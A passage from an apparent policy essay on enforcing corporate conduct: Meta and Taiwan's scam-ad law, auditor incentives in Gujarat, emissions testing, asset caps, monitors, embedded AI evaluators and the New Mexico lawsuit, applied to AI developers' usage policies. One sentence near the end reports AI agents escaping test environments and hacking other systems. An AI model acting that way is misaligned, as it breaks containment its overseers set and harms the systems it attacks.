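Meta clearly changed its conduct, but it is less clear how much fraud this stopped. In tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta measured the early effect of verification alone, while the government counted two kinds of scam and included the effect of its other measures, such as an AI system that scans Meta's ads. The government also had a reason to present its law as a success. Verification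 alone may well have achieved only the smaller reduction, since fraudsters can use borrowed or forged documents. Meta found that verified advertisers still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, but this again doesn't show how many remained. A small test by the Reuters reporter Horwitz is more informative. He wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that when he tried to place his fake investment ads that year, Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, both of which require verification.

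Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025. Most of that was one fine for incomplete information about advertisers in 23 cases, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025). That fine came to about $22,000 a case, an eighth of what regulators had threatened for each scam ad. A company that complies pays little, so the low total doesn't mean the threat failed. But if Meta comes to expect the smaller fines, the threat will deter it less.

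Some of the fraud also moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. Staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would be too. If a scammer had been spending equally in ten countries, the other nine would each get 11% more of the ads, and the worldwide total would stay the same. This was partly Meta's choice, because it could have stopped running an ad everywhere once the advertiser failed to identify itself in Taiwan.

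Hong Kong relied on cooperation instead. In 2025 Meta's staff helped regulators there draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", and a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that verification is only one of many ways to protect investors.

### Penalties that companies can afford

Most penalties are much smaller than the one Taiwan threatened. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads that earned it $7 billion a year. By August 2026, New Mexico had won $942 million from Meta in a case about children's safety, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At its 2025 profit of about $60 billion a year, Meta would earn $942 million in under six days.

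A penalty can instead depend on what the company earned. In 2011 Google forfeited $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. The sum covered Google's revenue from the ads and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Making a company give up money it earned from wrongdoing is called disgorgement, which is different from a fine.

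Google had changed its conduct two years earlier. FDA Law Blog's *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising; What is Next?* (2011) reports that Google acted against foreign pharmacies in 2009. According to the post, prosecutors said Google had failed to do so for the previous six years and had actively helped some of the pharmacies reach Americans. Google knew of the investigation by 2009, so fear of the outcome seems to have been enough to make it act.

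Making a company give up only the money it made is a weak deterrent, because a company with any chance of keeping that money still gains on average. Google's forfeiture was a stronger deterrent because it also included money the pharmacies had earned.

For AI developers, penalties that scale with revenue can be far larger than fixed ones. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, or about $1 million every twelve minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of those nine months' revenue alone would be about $1 billion.

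### Auditors whom the company cannot choose

Regulators need to know about violations before they can fine anyone, and they often rely on auditors whom the companies hire. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to pay a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year. Regulators could bar dishonest auditors, and no firm was allowed to audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

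*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial of 473 factories. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 were each randomly assigned an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

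Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on factories that could not choose their auditor. This is good evidence that the auditors' incentives, rather than their skill, made the difference.

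The factories' emissions also fell by 28% (0.21 standard deviations), according to Duflo and colleagues. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to nearly one in ten factories. Accurate reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

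The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses mattered most. Auditors of a usage policy would have to judge what a customer intended, which is harder than measuring dust.

Several proposals would apply the same idea to AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest, but warns that it may cause delays and that private auditors may get less access than a government agency would. Experts are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, but points out that excluding everyone with industry ties could leave too few qualified auditors.

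### Testing cars on the road

After Volkswagen's deception, regulators stopped relying only on a test that software could recognize. In September 2015, a week after making the case public, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars in ordinary driving conditions. Those tests led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. Fiat Chrysler denied intending to cheat, but its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

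The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests with portable equipment for new car models in September 2017. The first version allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides, but many earlier models had emitted several times the limit. In later roadside measurements, diesel cars approved under the new test were much cleaner. Carmakers can still tune an engine for the temperatures and driving styles that the test covers.

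For an AI developer, the equivalent is a regulator with the legal right to send prohibited requests from ordinary paid accounts.

### Stopping a company from growing

A limit on growth costs a company more the longer it takes to reform, unlike a fine, which it pays once. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 assets of about $1.95 trillion until it improved its governance and risk controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. In October 2024 the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's two American banks at $434 billion, and it can make them shrink by up to 7% a year if they miss their deadlines. TD Bank's flat budget had let it grow without paying for more compliance, but the cap makes growth at its American banks depend on compliance.

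Wells Fargo took more than seven years to satisfy the Federal Reserve, and some misconduct continued under the cap. In December 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mistreating borrowers and account holders, partly because of that continued misconduct. Nobody knows how quickly the bank would have reformed if it had faced only fines.

A regulator could similarly bar an AI developer from taking on new business customers until it had cleared its backlog of flagged accounts. This would immediately affect a company whose revenue grows by 47% in a quarter. No California or EU law provides for this penalty when a company fails to enforce its usage policy.

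### Monitors and embedded evaluators

Courts and prosecutors often appoint an independent monitor, an outsider who checks that a company reforms. HSBC's monitor worked there for almost five years after the bank's 2012 settlement, and prosecutors dropped the charges when the settlement expired. Outsiders cannot judge his work well, because an appeals court ruled in 2017 that the public had no right to read his report. In 2020 journalists revealed that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, after it had learned of fraud allegations and while the monitor was in place. Volkswagen's monitor certified its reformed compliance program in 2020, but certification shows that a program meets a standard and cannot guarantee that nobody will evade it. Companies pay their monitors and usually propose the candidates, so monitoring has some of the weaknesses that the Gujarat trial removed.

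AI developers have begun to give outsiders access without a court order. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

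The comparison with bank examiners is only partly reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Examiners also depend on what a bank tells them. TD Bank's executives, for example, gave the OCC empty assurances about new monitoring.

There is a little evidence that such scrutiny affects what a developer admits. On November 5, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had before October 2025. It also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, so METR may not have caused the change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR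 considered most informative.

### Who exposes misconduct

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) traced who first revealed the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19%, industry regulators 16%, journalists 14%, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 6%. These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, and a company can enforce its rules loosely without committing fraud. But at Meta, Danske and Volkswagen too, the public learned more from leaked documents, an employee's warning and university researchers, respectively, than from the companies' auditors.

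Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under American law, people who expose frauds against the government receive a share of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. In the published version of their study, they found that reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists.

The SEC offers similar rewards, paying 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee might qualify by reporting that an AI developer had misled investors about its violating revenue, but not by reporting that a sales executive had protected a spammer, unless the company had also broken securities law. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, but it offers no reward and doesn't cover a report about the spammer.

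### Suing over broken promises

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 for misleading people about its conduct. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of users, and Facebook had promised to investigate suspicious apps and tell everyone affected. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders were misleading. The statements dated from 2010 to 2021 (The Dispute Index, *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty*, 2026). Some concerned privacy or hate speech, and others concerned the "equal enforcement" of Facebook's community standards (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026).

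In a court case that tested the gap between Facebook's stated policy and its practice, Judge Francis Mathew found that the company kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Facebook had told users about the misuse of their data by only two apps out of thousands.

Jurors multiplied the number of misleading statements by their potential audience in the state to get about 43.9 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. On October 21 Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays. That summer, 46 other states and two territories had settled with Meta for a combined $459 million.

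The penalty may well shrink. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes legal experts who doubt that each person who might have seen a statement counts as a separate violation. Meta says that New Mexico did not prove anyone was misled and that such a large penalty would be unconstitutional. According to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026), it also told the judge that businesses would "flee New Mexico in droves". Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to take three or four years. The judge had not yet decided whether to appoint a monitor, so there is no evidence so far that the case has changed Meta's conduct.

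It does give AI developers a reason to be careful about what they claim. A developer could face a similar lawsuit if it promised to act quickly against fraud but its records showed that it kept known fraudsters for months. Such a case can also get around the protection Section 230 gives platforms. In its separate case about children's safety, the New Mexico Department of Justice deliberately sued over Meta's own conduct rather than its users' posts.

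### Which measures reach a usage policy?

| Measure | Everyday misuse, such as spam and fraud | Catastrophic risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities disclosure | Yes, if it matters to investors | Yes, if it matters to investors | Protects investors, not victims |
| State laws on deceptive statements | Yes, if the developer misled the public | Yes, on the same condition | A developer can promise less |
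| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Small maximum penalty |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Very little | Yes | No standard for banning customers |
| Embedded evaluators | Not so far | Yes | The developer agrees to the access |

So far, the most information about everyday misuse has come from disclosures required by securities law. Anthropic published its estimate of 5% to 7% because it was selling shares, and it must now file regular reports as a listed company. OpenAI has not listed, so it does not have to. But securities law requires companies to be honest with investors, not to enforce their own rules. A company could lawfully tell investors that it earns a great deal from spammers and expects to continue doing so.

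Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). A developer's technical documentation must include its acceptable use policy, but the AI Act doesn't specify how quickly the developer must ban a spammer. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, which concerns containment rather than misuse by customers. The Act has directly covered one kind of everyday misuse since December 2, when it banned AI apps that undress people in photographs. xAI had briefly charged a subscription for this use.

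The embedded evaluators could review usage policies too, but the four groups OpenAI chose specialize in what models can do and how they work. Someone would have to ask them, or an ordinary auditor, to examine the records of flagged accounts.

### The costs of outside pressure

Checks cost small businesses proportionately more than large ones. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Meta says it turned the company down because the process was too slow. For a florist who spends $50 on ads, $20 is 40% of the budget, but for a retailer who spends $100,000 it is trivial. Exempting small advertisers would not work, because a scammer can open a hundred small accounts. Exempting small AI developers is more reasonable, and SB 53 applies its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

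Verification also threatens privacy. A platform that collects millions of identity documents becomes a target for thieves, and a dissident may have good reason not to give it his real name. Auditors of an AI developer might have to read customers' medical questions or trade secrets. They can work from small samples with the names removed, but some prompts contain details that identify their author anyway.

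Violators may also move to a laxer provider. If a careful developer bans a hundred spammers and sixty of them carry on elsewhere, the developer loses the revenue from all hundred, but only forty stop spamming. A law that covers every developer would help, but it would do little about models people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers. Taiwan's experience suggests that regulators should also check whether a company has itself moved the problem to another country.

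Liability for broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that has never said how fast it acts on reports of fraud cannot be sued for misstating its speed. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a vague framework is easier to comply with. A law can avoid this by setting the standard itself, or by requiring companies to report figures such as the time from a confirmed violation to a ban. Taiwan's law made an unverified scam ad an offense regardless of Meta's own rules, so regulators did not have to show that Meta had promised to verify anyone.
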